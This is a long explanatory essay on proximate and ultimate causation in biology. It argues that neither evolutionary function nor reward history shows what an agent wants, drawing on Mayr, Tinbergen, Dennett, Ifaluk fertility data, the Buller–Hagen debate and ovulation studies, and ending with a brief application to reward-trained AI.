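# Proximate Mechanism, Ultimate Function and What Agents Really Want

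## How a behaviour works, why it exists, and what its owner wants

Biologists explain a behaviour by its proximate cause, the mechanism that produces it in the animal now, and by its ultimate cause, the evolutionary reason the animal has that mechanism. Neither explanation describes what the animal wants. People nevertheless infer wants directly from them, concluding that human beings want offspring because evolution favoured fertile ancestors, or that they want only pleasure because pleasure shapes what they do. Similarly, developers train many AI systems with a numerical score called reward, and some writers infer that these systems want reward.

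*Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) uses infant crying to distinguish how a behaviour works from why it exists. Hunger, cold or separation from a parent sets off the crying, and circuits in the infant's brain carry it out. Crying exists because it brought ancestral infants food and protection, and infants who stayed silent when in need were more likely to die. These explanations do not compete, and understanding crying requires both.

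Everything in the previous paragraph is compatible with several accounts of what the infant wants. It might want milk, warmth, its mother, or only for the discomfort to stop. Perhaps it wants nothing, if crying in the first weeks of life is closer to sneezing than to asking. It surely does not want to live long enough to reproduce, because it has no idea of reproduction, although surviving to reproduce is close to the evolutionary reason why it cries.

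### Mayr's warbler and Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists had distinguished proximate from ultimate causes as early as the 1930s, but *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), by the Harvard zoologist Ernst Mayr, made the distinction standard. Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four answers, all of which he considered legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. It has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain signals from the environment, unlike the screech owl nesting beside it, which stays. The shortening days had made it ready to migrate. On 25 August, a mass of cold air passed over with northerly winds. Mayr classed the lack of winter food and the inherited constitution as ultimate causes, and the day length and the weather as proximate ones.

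He thought that overlooking the difference had led biologists into a lot of pointless argument. His example came from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb replied that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. Loeb was right about the thyroid, but the earlier writers were answering a different question, so his reply didn't refute them.

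Mayr also held that an individual carrying a programme, including a programmed computer, can act purposefully, but that a historical process such as natural selection cannot. The warbler's flight is therefore purposeful in his sense. Being purposeful in this sense requires much less than wanting, since a computer running a payroll qualifies.

Two years later, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division in *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963). He took three problems that people credited to the biologist Julian Huxley (causation, survival value and evolution) and added a fourth, ontogeny, which is the development of the individual. The table applies all four to the infant and shows where biologists usually place each in Mayr's distinction.

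| Tinbergen's problem | The question about crying | Usual placing |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | What sets the crying off, and through what machinery? | Proximate |
| Ontogeny | How does crying develop and change during the infant's life? | Proximate |
| Survival value | What does crying contribute to survival? | Ultimate |
| Evolution | From what ancestral behaviour did crying descend, and by what steps? | Ultimate |

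Tinbergen's four questions overlap. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, observes that survival value helps drive evolution, and that development (ontogeny) has its own mechanisms and its own effects on fitness. Tinbergen knew this, and called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". Treating development as a separate question is still useful because it covers learning. What an animal has learned is neither the immediate trigger of its behaviour nor part of its species' evolution, which is easy to forget when explanations are divided only into proximate and ultimate.

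None of the four questions is specifically about what the animal wants. If the animal has a want, it belongs in the answer about causation, because a want is a state inside the animal that, together with its beliefs, helps produce the behaviour now. Most of the mechanisms behind behaviour are not wants. For example, shortening days prepare the warbler to leave, but the warbler need not want anything to do with day length.

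The function of a trait is the effect for which selection retained it or, for a learned behaviour, the effect for which learning retained it. One function of crying, for example, is to bring care. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution to later generations. Inclusive fitness adds the organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. A want is intrinsic if the agent wants something for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it as a means to something else. Most people who want a train ticket, for example, want it instrumentally.

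Philosophers often call an intrinsic want an "ultimate desire", which is unrelated to Mayr's "ultimate cause". An ultimate cause lies in the history of a species, and nobody need have it in mind. An intrinsic want is a state of a particular mind, however it arose. For example, an infant may want to be held for the sake of being held, and that want isn't instrumental just because being held kept the infant's ancestors alive.

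### Reasons that nobody has

Part of the trouble is that evolutionary explanations often take the form of reasons. When a predator approaches the nest, ground-nesting birds of several distantly related species flutter along as if a wing were broken, which draws the predator away from the chicks. In a 1983 article that Benzon (2015) quotes at length in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote out what a bird would have to think if it really meant to deceive: my chicks are helpless once this animal finds them; it will find them unless something distracts it; it would chase me if it thought it could catch me; and it would think so if I seemed unable to fly.

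Dennett considered it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. More realistically, a bird sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to do the dance. The reasoning still explains why the dance evolved, and why birds perform it on just these occasions. Dennett said that Mother Nature recognised the reason, then added, "That is to say: nobody." He called this kind of reason a free-floating rationale. It explains a behaviour even though neither the bird nor any of its ancestors represented it.

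The philosophical blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) applies the idea to ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest. This makes the nest cleaner, and hygiene is the rationale for the behaviour. But the ants react to a chemical cue and have no concept of hygiene or death.

Benzon dislikes the term because he thinks it treats an idea in an observer's mind as an object in the world. For him, it would be enough to say that the rationale is one of our concepts and corresponds to a pattern in how birds, chicks and predators interact. Dennett's defence is that rationales are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had long before there were physicists. He also pointed out that rationales support predictions. For example, we should not expect eye spots on the wings of moths whose predators are bats and not birds, because a visual trick is wasted on a bat. Benzon and Dennett disagree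 about what sort of thing a rationale is, but that question can stay open here because both agree that the bird does not have the rationale in mind, which is what matters for wants.

### Two faulty inferences

With these terms in place, one can state the two mistakes as arguments.

(1) The fitness inference:

- The behaviour exists because it raised fitness.
- Therefore, the agent aims at fitness.

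(2) The reward inference:

- Pleasure or reward produced the behaviour, or the agent learned the behaviour through pleasure or reward.
- Therefore, the agent aims at pleasure or reward.

Neither is valid as it stands. The fitness inference needs a further premise:

(1a) If a behaviour exists because it had a certain effect, then its owner aims at that effect.

This premise is false. The ants are a counter-example, and so is the broken-wing display if Dennett is right about birds. There should be many more, because selection retains a behaviour that has had the effect often enough, whether or not any animal sought that effect. Mayr wrote that selection favours programmes that guarantee an immediate and correct reaction to food, an enemy or a mate. A warbler that responds to day length leaves before the frost without any concept of winter. If it had to work out how staying would affect its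 number of descendants, it would need a much more powerful brain for the same result and would probably leave late.

The reward inference needs a premise of its own:

(2a) Whatever moves an agent to act, or made the act more likely in the past, is what the agent acts for.

This is also false, but for different reasons for present and past causes. The pleasure of thinking about a swim may be a present cause that gets someone out of the chair and down to the lake. It does not follow that the person is after pleasure and regards the swim as a means to it. They may simply want to swim, and the pleasure may be part of how that want moves them to act. As for past causes, an event that strengthened a habit last year is over, and the fact that it happened does not show what the agent is trying to bring about today.

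The conclusions may be true in particular cases. Some people do want descendants, and nearly everyone wants pleasure at some time. The mistake is to treat the causal history as settling the question, when (1a) and (2a) still need proof.

### Learning as a second selection process

Few biologists would accept the fitness inference if it were written out. The reward inference may repeat the same mistake on a shorter time scale, but it is harder to spot. Pleasure occurs inside the animal, in the present, so in evolutionary terms it is a proximate mechanism. Someone who has learned not to confuse ultimate with proximate causes may therefore conclude that the animal wants the pleasure rather than fitness, which looks like a correction of the first inference.

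The reason is that reward also selects behaviour. Suppose that an infant cries in various ways and at various times, and a parent sometimes picks it up. If being picked up is rewarding, the crying that preceded it becomes more frequent, and crying that nobody answered becomes less frequent. After some weeks the infant cries regularly when a parent puts it down in the evening. This process resembles natural selection in that behaviour varied, some variants had a certain consequence, and those variants persisted because of it. Reward explains why the infant has this habit and not another, just as fitness explains an inherited trait. Concluding that the infant cries for reward would require assuming that a creature aims at whatever did the selecting, which is premise (1a) applied to learning instead of evolution.

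Natural selection produced the capacity to learn, which is itself a selection process. Mayr noted that a programme that improves behaviour through feedback gives its owner a better chance of survival than one that does not. In evolutionary terms, reward is a proximate cause of behaviour, but within learning it selects which behaviours are repeated. Reinforcement learning, the kind of AI training that uses reward, works by this second process without natural selection, and each update makes rewarded outputs more probable.

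The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to keep the levels apart. A triggering cause sets an event off, and a structuring cause is responsible for the arrangement that lets the trigger have that effect. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. Similarly, being put down in the evening triggers the infant's crying. The earlier occasions on which a parent came are structuring causes, because they are why being put down now makes the infant cry. Natural selection is also a structuring cause, but it operated over many generations rather than a few weeks. Mayr's scheme counts natural selection as an ultimate cause, but not the weeks of learning.

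Past reward, then, can be a structuring cause of a habit without being what the agent now wants. The infant may now cry in order to be held, in order to feel better, or from habit alone, and the history of earlier pick-ups would be the same in each case. Dretske drew the distinction between structuring and triggering causes to show that facts about what an inner state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it. Philosophers dispute whether he succeeded. If he did, what an animal represents helps to explain what it does, but a record of past rewards is not enough to establish what it represents.

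Reward and fitness differ in a way that slightly favours the reward inference. A warbler cannot notice its own fitness, but an animal can notice pleasure, remember it and perhaps expect it, so it could at least want pleasure. The conclusion of the reward inference is therefore a more serious hypothesis than that of the fitness inference, though it still needs evidence of its own.

### Separating the candidates

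The general method for finding out what an agent wants is to find or create a situation where it must choose between the things it might want, and see which it pursues. Ordinarily these things go together, and the habit or instinct would not have survived if they hadn't. Watching an agent in the setting that shaped it therefore reveals little about which of them it wants.

Mayr's paper contains an example of each kind, though he used them to show that some inherited programmes are more specific than others. A newly hatched gosling follows the first moving object it meets, preferably one that also calls, and treats it as its parent. In the wild this object is nearly always its mother, so "follow your mother" and "follow the first thing that moves" describe the same behaviour. An experimenter can separate the two by making the first moving object something other than a goose, which the gosling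 then follows. No experiment is needed with cowbirds, because they grow up in the nests of other species, such as song sparrows or warblers. As soon as a young cowbird is independent, it seeks out other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one, so it is not simply drawn to the kind of bird that reared it.

The same method would work on the ants. If an ant responds to the chemical alone, it should carry off a healthy nestmate smeared with the chemical and ignore a corpse washed clean of it.

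These cases show which feature of the world guides the behaviour, but not whether the animal also has a want. To find that out, an observer would look for flexibility, such as whether the gosling finds a new way to its adopted parent when something blocks the old one. The agent must also be able to tell that the candidate objects of its want have been separated. If an infant cannot distinguish its mother from a stranger, its calm in the stranger's arms is no evidence that it wants to be held and does not care by whom. One candidate may also be a means to the other. A person who stops buying train tickets when the trains stop running wanted the tickets only as a means to travel. To identify an intrinsic want, one therefore has to break the link between the supposed means and end, make sure the agent knows it is broken, and see what the agent still pursues. Even then, the agent may want some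 third thing that was present on every trial, so a single test that excludes one candidate can rarely establish the one that remains.

### The objection that development and behaviour steer evolution

All of this relies on Mayr's distinction, which has serious critics. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) argue that the warbler was a conveniently easy case. Birds migrate in response to the seasons but do not change them, so causation runs only from environment to organism. In other cases it runs in both directions. The peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred certain tails, and those preferences evolved along with the tails. A peahen's choice of mate is a proximate cause, partly shaped by her experience during development, but it is also part of the ultimate explanation of the tail. Earthworms alter the structure and chemistry of the soil,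 which then exerts selection on their descendants, for example on the organs that regulate their water balance. People who planted crops and kept animals changed their diet, which created selection for genes that help to digest it.

Development may also make some variants more likely to arise than others, and so influence which path evolution takes. Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, gives the example of the horse's single-toed hoof. The usual ultimate explanation is that ancestral horses with smaller side toes survived and reproduced at higher rates. Biologists who study the evolution of development would add to this explanation the developmental mechanisms that allowed the side toes to shrink. Brown regards leaving such mechanisms out as an empirical bet that they seldom affect the outcome, and the critics think that bet is probably wrong.

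The critics do not, however, reject the difference between asking how a behaviour works and asking why it exists. In *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012) write that the distinction "retains explanatory value today". They object to how it is applied, especially to the belief that development is irrelevant to evolution. Massimo Pigliucci, who worked on the question with Raphael Scholl, defends what he calls a lean version in *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. In this version, the two questions involve different comparisons. The first is why this bird flies south when an otherwise identical bird without the same neural mechanism does not. The second is why these birds fly south when a population with a different history of selection does not. The lean version does not imply that development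 has no influence on evolution.

The lean version is enough to show why the two inferences fail. Both lack a premise that leads from the causes of a behaviour to the aims of its owner. Laland and colleagues add more causes, and causation that runs in both directions, but they do not supply that premise. If anything, their argument gives some support to the account of learning above. They report that researchers who study cultural evolution regard the social transmission of knowledge as a historical process that can itself account for the design of human behaviour, and so as a second source of ultimate explanations, though whether to count it as one is disputed in research on human cooperation. If it is one, then a process of selection other than the natural selection of genes would explain why people behave as they do. As with natural selection, it would not follow that people aim at whatever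 that process favours.

The objection does show that wants may be ultimate causes as well as proximate ones. If peahens' preferences helped to produce the peacock's tail, those preferences belong in the evolutionary explanation. But a biologist has to find out what peahens prefer by watching them choose between males. Even if the hens that chose long-tailed males left more descendants, it would not follow that a hen is aiming for descendants when she chooses.

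## The claim that people want to leave descendants

By the late 1970s some anthropologists were testing evolutionary theory on humans by counting how many children people had. Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, state the prediction behind this work, that human behaviour will promote maximum reproductive success, through a person's own offspring and through other relatives. William Irons, of the same school, had drawn a narrower prediction from it. If people strive for the goals their culture sets, such as wealth or rank, then the better they do at reaching those goals, the more children they should have as a result.

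Both predictions concern only what people do and how many children result, so one can accept them without any opinion about what people want. But it is easy to describe the school's findings in terms of motives. Nettle and Pollet (2008) report that Irons and some later historians concluded that men strive for wealth and status "in order to" convert them into reproductive success. The biologist Richard Alexander (1990) was more careful, holding that the goals people actually seek may be only distant correlates of reproductive success. Someone may seek a reputation, which tends to go with power, which tends to go with wealth, which tends to go with the means of raising children. Reproductive success may not be among this person's conscious motives, and they may vehemently deny that it is their goal, which leaves it unclear in what sense they are pursuing it.

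### Counting children on Ifaluk

In 1983, Turke and Betzig collected data on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll of about half a square mile with 446 inhabitants. People there lived mainly on taro, breadfruit and fish, and a household could earn $10 to $30 a month by selling copra (dried coconut). But the American-run administration paid 13 men full-time wages of $1 to $3 an hour, mostly for teaching at the elementary school, and employed four more part-time. These men's families had kerosene stoves, transistor radios and more Western food than other families. Rank was separate from wealth. Seven men held or exercised the office of chief, which passes to the eldest son of the chief's eldest sister. Ten others were possible successors, and two served as chiefs' advisors.

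Turke and Betzig used genealogies to work out how many children the living men had fathered in each five-year span between 16 and 50. They then added up the averages to estimate lifetime fertility for each group.

| Men on Ifaluk | Estimated children in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Full-time salary | 11.10 |
| Any salary, present or past | 7.99 |
| Chiefs, possible successors and advisors | 5.63 |
| Possible successors only | 6.57 |
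| Chiefs only | 3.30 |
| Neither salary nor chiefly status | 4.05 |
| All men | 5.35 |

The highest figure is unreliable because, for ages above 35, it is based on one man. But other comparisons show the same pattern. Full-time salaried men had their first child at about 22, and other men at nearly 25. One of the 24 men who had ever drawn a salary was childless, compared with 20 of the 58 other men over 26.

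Chiefs were the exception. Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had made some of them sterile, because one had fathered no children in more than 40 years of marriage to three successive wives. Without the suspected cases, the chiefs' average rises to 6.0.

Turke and Betzig also considered whether having more children led to wealth or a salary, rather than the reverse. Children probably did not make their fathers rich, because people under 20 on Ifaluk did very little productive work. The community probably did not give men jobs for having large families, because nearly all the salaried men had been hired before they started a family or soon afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that on Ifaluk a salary led to more children.

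It is much less clear that the men wanted a salary in order to have more children. By Turke and Betzig's own account, a man with money is in demand as a husband, so he marries early and has a wide choice of wives. His wife is probably better fed, and she can wean each baby sooner on bought food, which shortens the time to the next birth. Every step would work just as well if he had taken the job to buy a radio. Turke and Betzig nevertheless wrote that Darwinian theory, unlike its rivals, predicts that people "strive to maximize genetic representation in future generations", and they presented their results as support for it.

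The paper's closest thing to evidence about motives is its epigraph. A thirty-year-old islander asks the anthropologist why she or he has come. The anthropologist answers that it is to see how people spend their time, and the islander replies that most of them spend it "trying to make babies". He may have been joking about sex. If he meant it literally, he was saying that people want babies, which is not the same as wanting as many descendants as possible.

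### What a count of offspring can show

The anthropologist Donald Symons thought that studies of this kind could reveal very little about the human mind. His *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) replied to Turke's defence of them. An adaptation is a trait that selection shaped to serve some function, so calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its past and how it is built. Whether the trait helps anyone reproduce today is a different question, and the answer can mislead because an adaptation may no longer help, while a trait that helps now may not have been selected for that function.

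Fever is his example of an adaptation that might look harmful. Suppose that fever helps the body to fight infection. People with the highest fevers will tend to have the worst infections, and they may well have fewer children than people who never fell ill. A researcher who correlated fever with number of children would conclude that fever was bad for reproduction, although selection had favoured it for its benefits. The taste for sugar is an adaptation because it guided our ancestors to food worth eating, whether or not it does people any good today. A trait can also correlate with number of children because a third factor causes both, or because the trait has a useful effect today that it did not evolve to have.

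Selection can only build mechanisms that respond to cues. Symons proposed that men evolved to find women most attractive at the age when they have become fertile but have not yet had a child. A mechanism in a man's brain could not detect a woman's age directly, only features of her appearance that reliably went with age in ancestral conditions. Where women use contraception, they typically keep that appearance for much longer, so it is no longer a reliable sign of that age. A man who responds to it is still doing what the mechanism evolved to make him do, however many children he has as a result.

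Symons also complained that different results would not have counted against the psychological assumption. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon had found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children than other men of their age. Chagnon assumed that people strive for what their culture esteems, and Symons pointed out that Chagnon would hardly have given up that assumption if the killers had had fewer children. A smaller example comes from Ifaluk, where chiefs had fewer children than men without rank. Turke and Betzig inferred that some of the chiefs were sterile, not that chiefs are indifferent to having descendants. They may be right about the sterility, but high fertility is weak evidence that people want descendants if low fertility does not count against it.

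He also described a case where people persistently do things that seem to leave them with fewer children. The Efe are hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, and tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn large amounts of food and goods. Efe men who smoked tended to have less wealth, and men with less wealth tended to be less successful in obtaining wives.

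The Efe's behaviour would be very odd if it were governed by its effect on their reproduction, but it is unsurprising if the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved when there was nothing of the kind to smoke. The case shows that someone can spend a large part of their working day on something that neither serves fitness nor looks like an attempt to serve it. It does not prove that Efe men have no wish for descendants, because addicts often act against things they badly want, and a smoker may not realise what smoking does to his marriage prospects.

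### Adaptation-executers

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two of Symons's allies, gave this view its best-known phrase when they wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Selection acted on past generations and left behind mechanisms that, together with an individual's current circumstances, produce behaviour. It cannot adjust that individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. The behaviour often serves fitness because the present often resembles the past, but nothing in the process ensures that it does.

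*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* gives the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers will ask how this increases Susan's fitness. The paper recommends asking instead what mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages. These questions can be answered even if the salt is bad for Susan. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about sugar on the website Read the Sequences. Our taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but we now live with cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

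Some of the mechanisms do work through goals, and Tooby and Cosmides suggest "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as likely examples. These can be intrinsic wants, like an infant's want to be held, even though they exist because ancestors who stayed warm and protected their infants left more descendants.

The widespread use of contraception tests this claim. For almost all of human history, people who had sex with the opposite sex were likely to have children, so wanting sex and wanting offspring would have led to much the same behaviour. Now people can have one without the other. Contraception is a much better test than the experiment in which a gosling follows a moving object instead of its mother, because the gosling doesn't know about the substitution, whereas couples who use contraception are relying on it to separate sex from having children.

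The United Nations estimated world fertility at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from around five in the 1960s. In more than half of all countries, it was below about 2.1, the level that keeps a population's size steady. Symons argued in 1990 that people in industrial societies typically choose to reproduce far below their potential. They know they could have more children, because they know of couples much like themselves, with ordinary means, who have very large families, but few choose to copy them.

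A defender of the fitness account can reply that a small family may be the better strategy, if two children with every advantage produce more grandchildren than six without. That may be true in some times and places, but someone would have to show it for each population, and Symons complained that such explanations tend to appear only after a behaviour has turned out to look maladaptive. The reply also does little to explain motives. Most people who stop at two children cite money, work, sleep or the size of the house, and seldom mention how many grandchildren they expect.

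So people generally don't want sex as a means to having offspring. Many do want children very much, and stop using contraception to have them, but few people seem to want as many descendants as possible.

### Hidden wants for the parts of fitness

One way to defend the fitness inference is to claim that people unconsciously desire the components of fitness, such as mates with good genes or many surviving children, though not fitness as a whole. The philosopher David Buller found claims like this scattered through the work of evolutionary psychologists and criticized them in *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*. In *Response to Buller*, the evolutionary psychologist Ed Hagen reproduced the article with his own comments between the paragraphs. He agreed that it is an error to infer motives from evolutionary explanations, and even that prominent evolutionists had made it, but he denied that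 the error was typical of his field.

Buller's argument depends on separating two meanings of "unconscious". Pat may be jealous of Kim's flirtation with Leslie without being aware of it. Buller calls such a motive personal. Apart from being hidden, it is like the motives we attribute to people every day. When someone judges how far away a cup is, the brain compares the slightly different images in the two eyes. The person is unaware of this comparison too, but it is a subpersonal process, part of the machinery that makes it possible to see the cup, rather than a hidden motive or belief. Discovering a personal unconscious motive would change our view of why someone acted, whereas discovering a subpersonal process only tells us how the motives and perceptions we already knew about work.

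Buller had no objection to evolutionary accounts of subpersonal processes, but he criticised passages such as the discussion of affairs by the biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis. They had reported that women are more likely to have sex with someone other than their partner around ovulation, and Buller read them as claiming that a woman's desire for her lover expresses an unconscious wish for sperm with better genes. They also suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom may be following an unconscious programme for reproduction. Buller asked why, if people had such programmes, condoms don't slip off more often and women don't forget their pills more often. People are good at getting what they want, so a goal they fail to reach this consistently probably isn't one they have.

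Buller anticipated the reply that the hidden goals belong to specialised parts of the mind that modern conditions have thwarted. If so, he argued, selection should have favoured minds that switch to general reasoning whenever a specialised mechanism keeps failing. Hagen rejected this, arguing that evolution cannot produce general-purpose adaptations. That claim is much disputed, but Buller does not need to refute it, because the simpler explanation of why contraception works so well is that its users want it to work.

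#### Good genes and good looks

Hagen had the stronger argument in one exchange with Buller, who argued that evolutionary psychologists are committed to positing hidden motives whether they admit it or not. Suppose a woman's mind uses bodily symmetry to judge which men have good genes. Buller argued that this information will not lead her to do anything unless she also has a motive concerning genes, so the theory requires her to want a partner with good genes.

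Hagen replied that the procedure gives the woman no information about genes. It measures symmetry subpersonally, and she is aware only that one man is more attractive than another. Her motive is to have sex with an attractive man. Genetic quality is part of the evolutionary explanation of why human beings find symmetry attractive, if they did evolve to do so. Hagen readily acknowledged that this is much the same as Buller's own conclusion, but it shows that the theory Buller was criticising doesn't require anyone to want good genes, the motive he objected to.

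Buller traced the confusion to the phrase "in order to". When someone goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, the thought of ice cream helps cause the trip. When a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother back into heat, the phrase means that killing cubs had this effect for ancestral lions, who left more offspring as a result. Because the phrase describes both motives and functions, it is easy to mix the two in one sequence, so that a man wants money in order to win a wife in order to spread his genes. The last step is a function, and the man may never have thought of it. The sentence about men who strive for wealth in order to convert it into reproductive success has the same ambiguity. It may well be true of Ifaluk as a claim about function.

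Buller's contrast makes it easy to miss a middle position, that people can have wants they don't recognise. Hagen imagines three men who are angry with their partners for going out. The first says that women should not be out at night, the second that she had promised to cook dinner, and the third that he is jealous of her friendship with another man. It makes sense to say that all three are jealous and that the first two do not know it. An evolutionary theory of jealousy might help somebody notice this. But Hagen says it makes no sense to add that the men are moved by an unconscious desire to increase their fitness. The evidence for an unrecognised want has to come from how the person behaves and feels, as it does with the jealous men.

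#### The Yanomamö infanticides

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson compared infanticide across many cultures. According to Buller's summary, they found that parents who kill an infant almost always do so when it protects their own reproduction, for example when the infant is unlikely to live or there isn't enough food to raise it. The one clear exception they found was among the Yanomamö, whose taboo forbids a woman to have sex from the time her pregnancy is discovered until the child is weaned. Some young couples killed the infant so that they could resume having sex sooner. Daly and Wilson considered this motive inconsistent with what evolutionary theory predicts.

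Buller thought it was puzzling only if one assumes that people want sex as a means to reproduction. If they want it for its own sake, they will sometimes pursue it at the expense of reproduction. Hagen answered that Buller had misidentified the puzzle. Parents also want to care for their children, and selection should have made that desire stronger than the desire for sex when the two conflict. Hagen therefore thought Daly and Wilson were right to ask why parents had acted on the desire for sex instead.

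Hagen is right that evolutionary theory predicts how strong different wants should be relative to each other, and these couples are a problem for such a prediction. But this dispute is about which of two wants should be stronger, and both sides now treat sex and the care of children as wants in their own right. The couples are an unusually clear test of whether people secretly want sex for the sake of offspring, because they knew they could either have sex soon or keep their child, and they chose sex.

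### How the ovulation findings have fared

Baker and Bellis's reading of affairs was part of a larger theory, the good genes ovulatory shift hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, women evolved to prefer men with signs of genetic quality, such as masculine or symmetrical features, on their fertile days, and reliable, investing partners on other days. Much of the early evidence came from small samples. Arslan, Schilling and colleagues (2018), in *Using 26 thousand diary entries to show ovulatory changes in sexual desire*, list influential studies of 51 women, 54 couples and 38 women.

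The proposed shift in preferences has fared poorly in tests. *Meta-Analysis of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Women's Mate Preferences* (Wood, Kressel and colleagues, 2014) pooled 58 reports, 13 of them unpublished, and found that fertile women showed no special desire for short-term sex with masculine, dominant or symmetrical men. The few significant effects appeared only in published work, shrank over the years, and came from studies that defined the fertile phase loosely. Another team analysed overlapping data in the same year and concluded that the shifts were real, so new and larger studies were needed to settle the question.

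Most of those have produced evidence against the hypothesis. *Time perception of attractive male faces and voices* (2025) describes the largest study to follow women's hormones over time, which had 584 participants and found no significant link between changes in hormone levels and a preference for masculine faces. *Birth control pills do not alter women's preferences for masculine faces* (Dolan, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 340 women took either an oral contraceptive or an identical-looking placebo for three months. The pill altered hormone levels as expected, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their preference for masculine or symmetrical faces. Within the placebo group, cycle phase made no significant difference either. The trial could have missed very small effects, and it tested only preferences for faces.

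A simpler change, a general rise in women's attraction to men around ovulation, has held up better. Arslan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and collected diary entries from 1,043 women, 421 of whom were not using hormonal contraception. Around ovulation, these 421 reported more desire for both other men and their own partners, and felt more desirable themselves. Juenger and colleagues followed 157 women over two cycles and found the result stated in their title, *Fertile women evaluate male bodies as more attractive, regardless of masculinity*. In a University of Göttingen study of men's behaviour, described in Neuroscience News' *What women really want*, fertile women also rated all the men slightly higher.

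One part of the original hypothesis is still disputed. If women seek better genes when fertile, those with unattractive partners should show the largest rise in interest in other men. Arslan's team did not find this pattern, and Arslan said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Women's Partner Choice* that the diaries held no evidence for the ovulatory shift hypothesis. *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality* (2022) objects that two coding errors distorted the analysis, and that the corrected data give considerable support to the predicted pattern. In reply, Arslan's team accepted that its design was not ideally suited to refuting the hypothesis.

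The best-supported finding so far is that women desire men in general, including their own partners, somewhat more around ovulation. This fits poorly with the idea that they are secretly seeking better genes than their partner's. Even if the disputed pattern turns out to be real, and women with unattractive partners are more drawn to other men on certain days, that would not show that they want better genes, because a woman can want an attractive man without any further motive.

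### Treating organisms as if they maximised fitness

Fitness is rarely what anyone wants, but biologists still talk as though it were because it helps them predict behaviour. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits an animal's surroundings, routinely ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and then find that animals do something close to it.

A well-known case concerns animals that feed on patches of food, such as a bird that moves from bush to bush. As the bird strips a bush of berries, finding the next one takes longer, and at some point it should leave. Let g(t) be the food it has gained after spending time t in a bush, and let T be the time it takes to fly to the next. Its average rate of intake over the whole cycle is

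g(t) / (T + t).

If one assumes that eating faster means leaving more offspring, the best moment to leave is the one that makes this rate as high as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

In words, the bird should leave when the rate at which it finds berries in this bush falls to its average rate for the whole cycle, including flying time. Birds should therefore stay longer in each bush when the bushes are further apart. This is Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, and foraging animals follow it approximately. Birds do not differentiate g(t), but a bird could come near the right answer by leaving whenever it has gone a certain time without finding a berry.

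The great advantage of predictions like this is that they need no knowledge of the animal's brain. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify them by proving mathematical links between the equations for gene frequencies under selection and those for an agent choosing its best option. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that it is appropriate to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its evolved traits work together towards a single end, which he calls unity of purpose. This unity breaks down, for instance, when some of an organism's genes spread at the expense of the rest.

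Even critics of Darwinian anthropology accept much of this. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) allow that talk of fitness-maximising can be a useful heuristic as long as nobody forgets it is a metaphor. Physicists, they note, happily say that a muon "wants to decay". Economists likewise explain people's choices by showing how they correspond to maximising utility. But Tooby and Cosmides insist that a correspondence between behaviour and fitness needs an explanation and is not itself one. Geographers could see that the coast of the Americas matches that of Europe and Africa long before plate tectonics explained why. The explanation for an animal's adaptive behaviour lies in its mechanisms, the selection that built them and the resemblance between its present surroundings and those of its ancestors.

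That last factor also indicates where the method can be trusted. It should work well for a wild bird in the kind of woodland where its species evolved, and badly for Efe smokers or couples using contraceptive pills, because in those cases the cues no longer predict the consequences. A biologist using the method can say that the bird behaves as if it were maximising its intake, and perhaps its fitness. The departure times don't show whether the bird wants berries, wants to stop feeling hungry or wants nothing, since they would be the same in each case.

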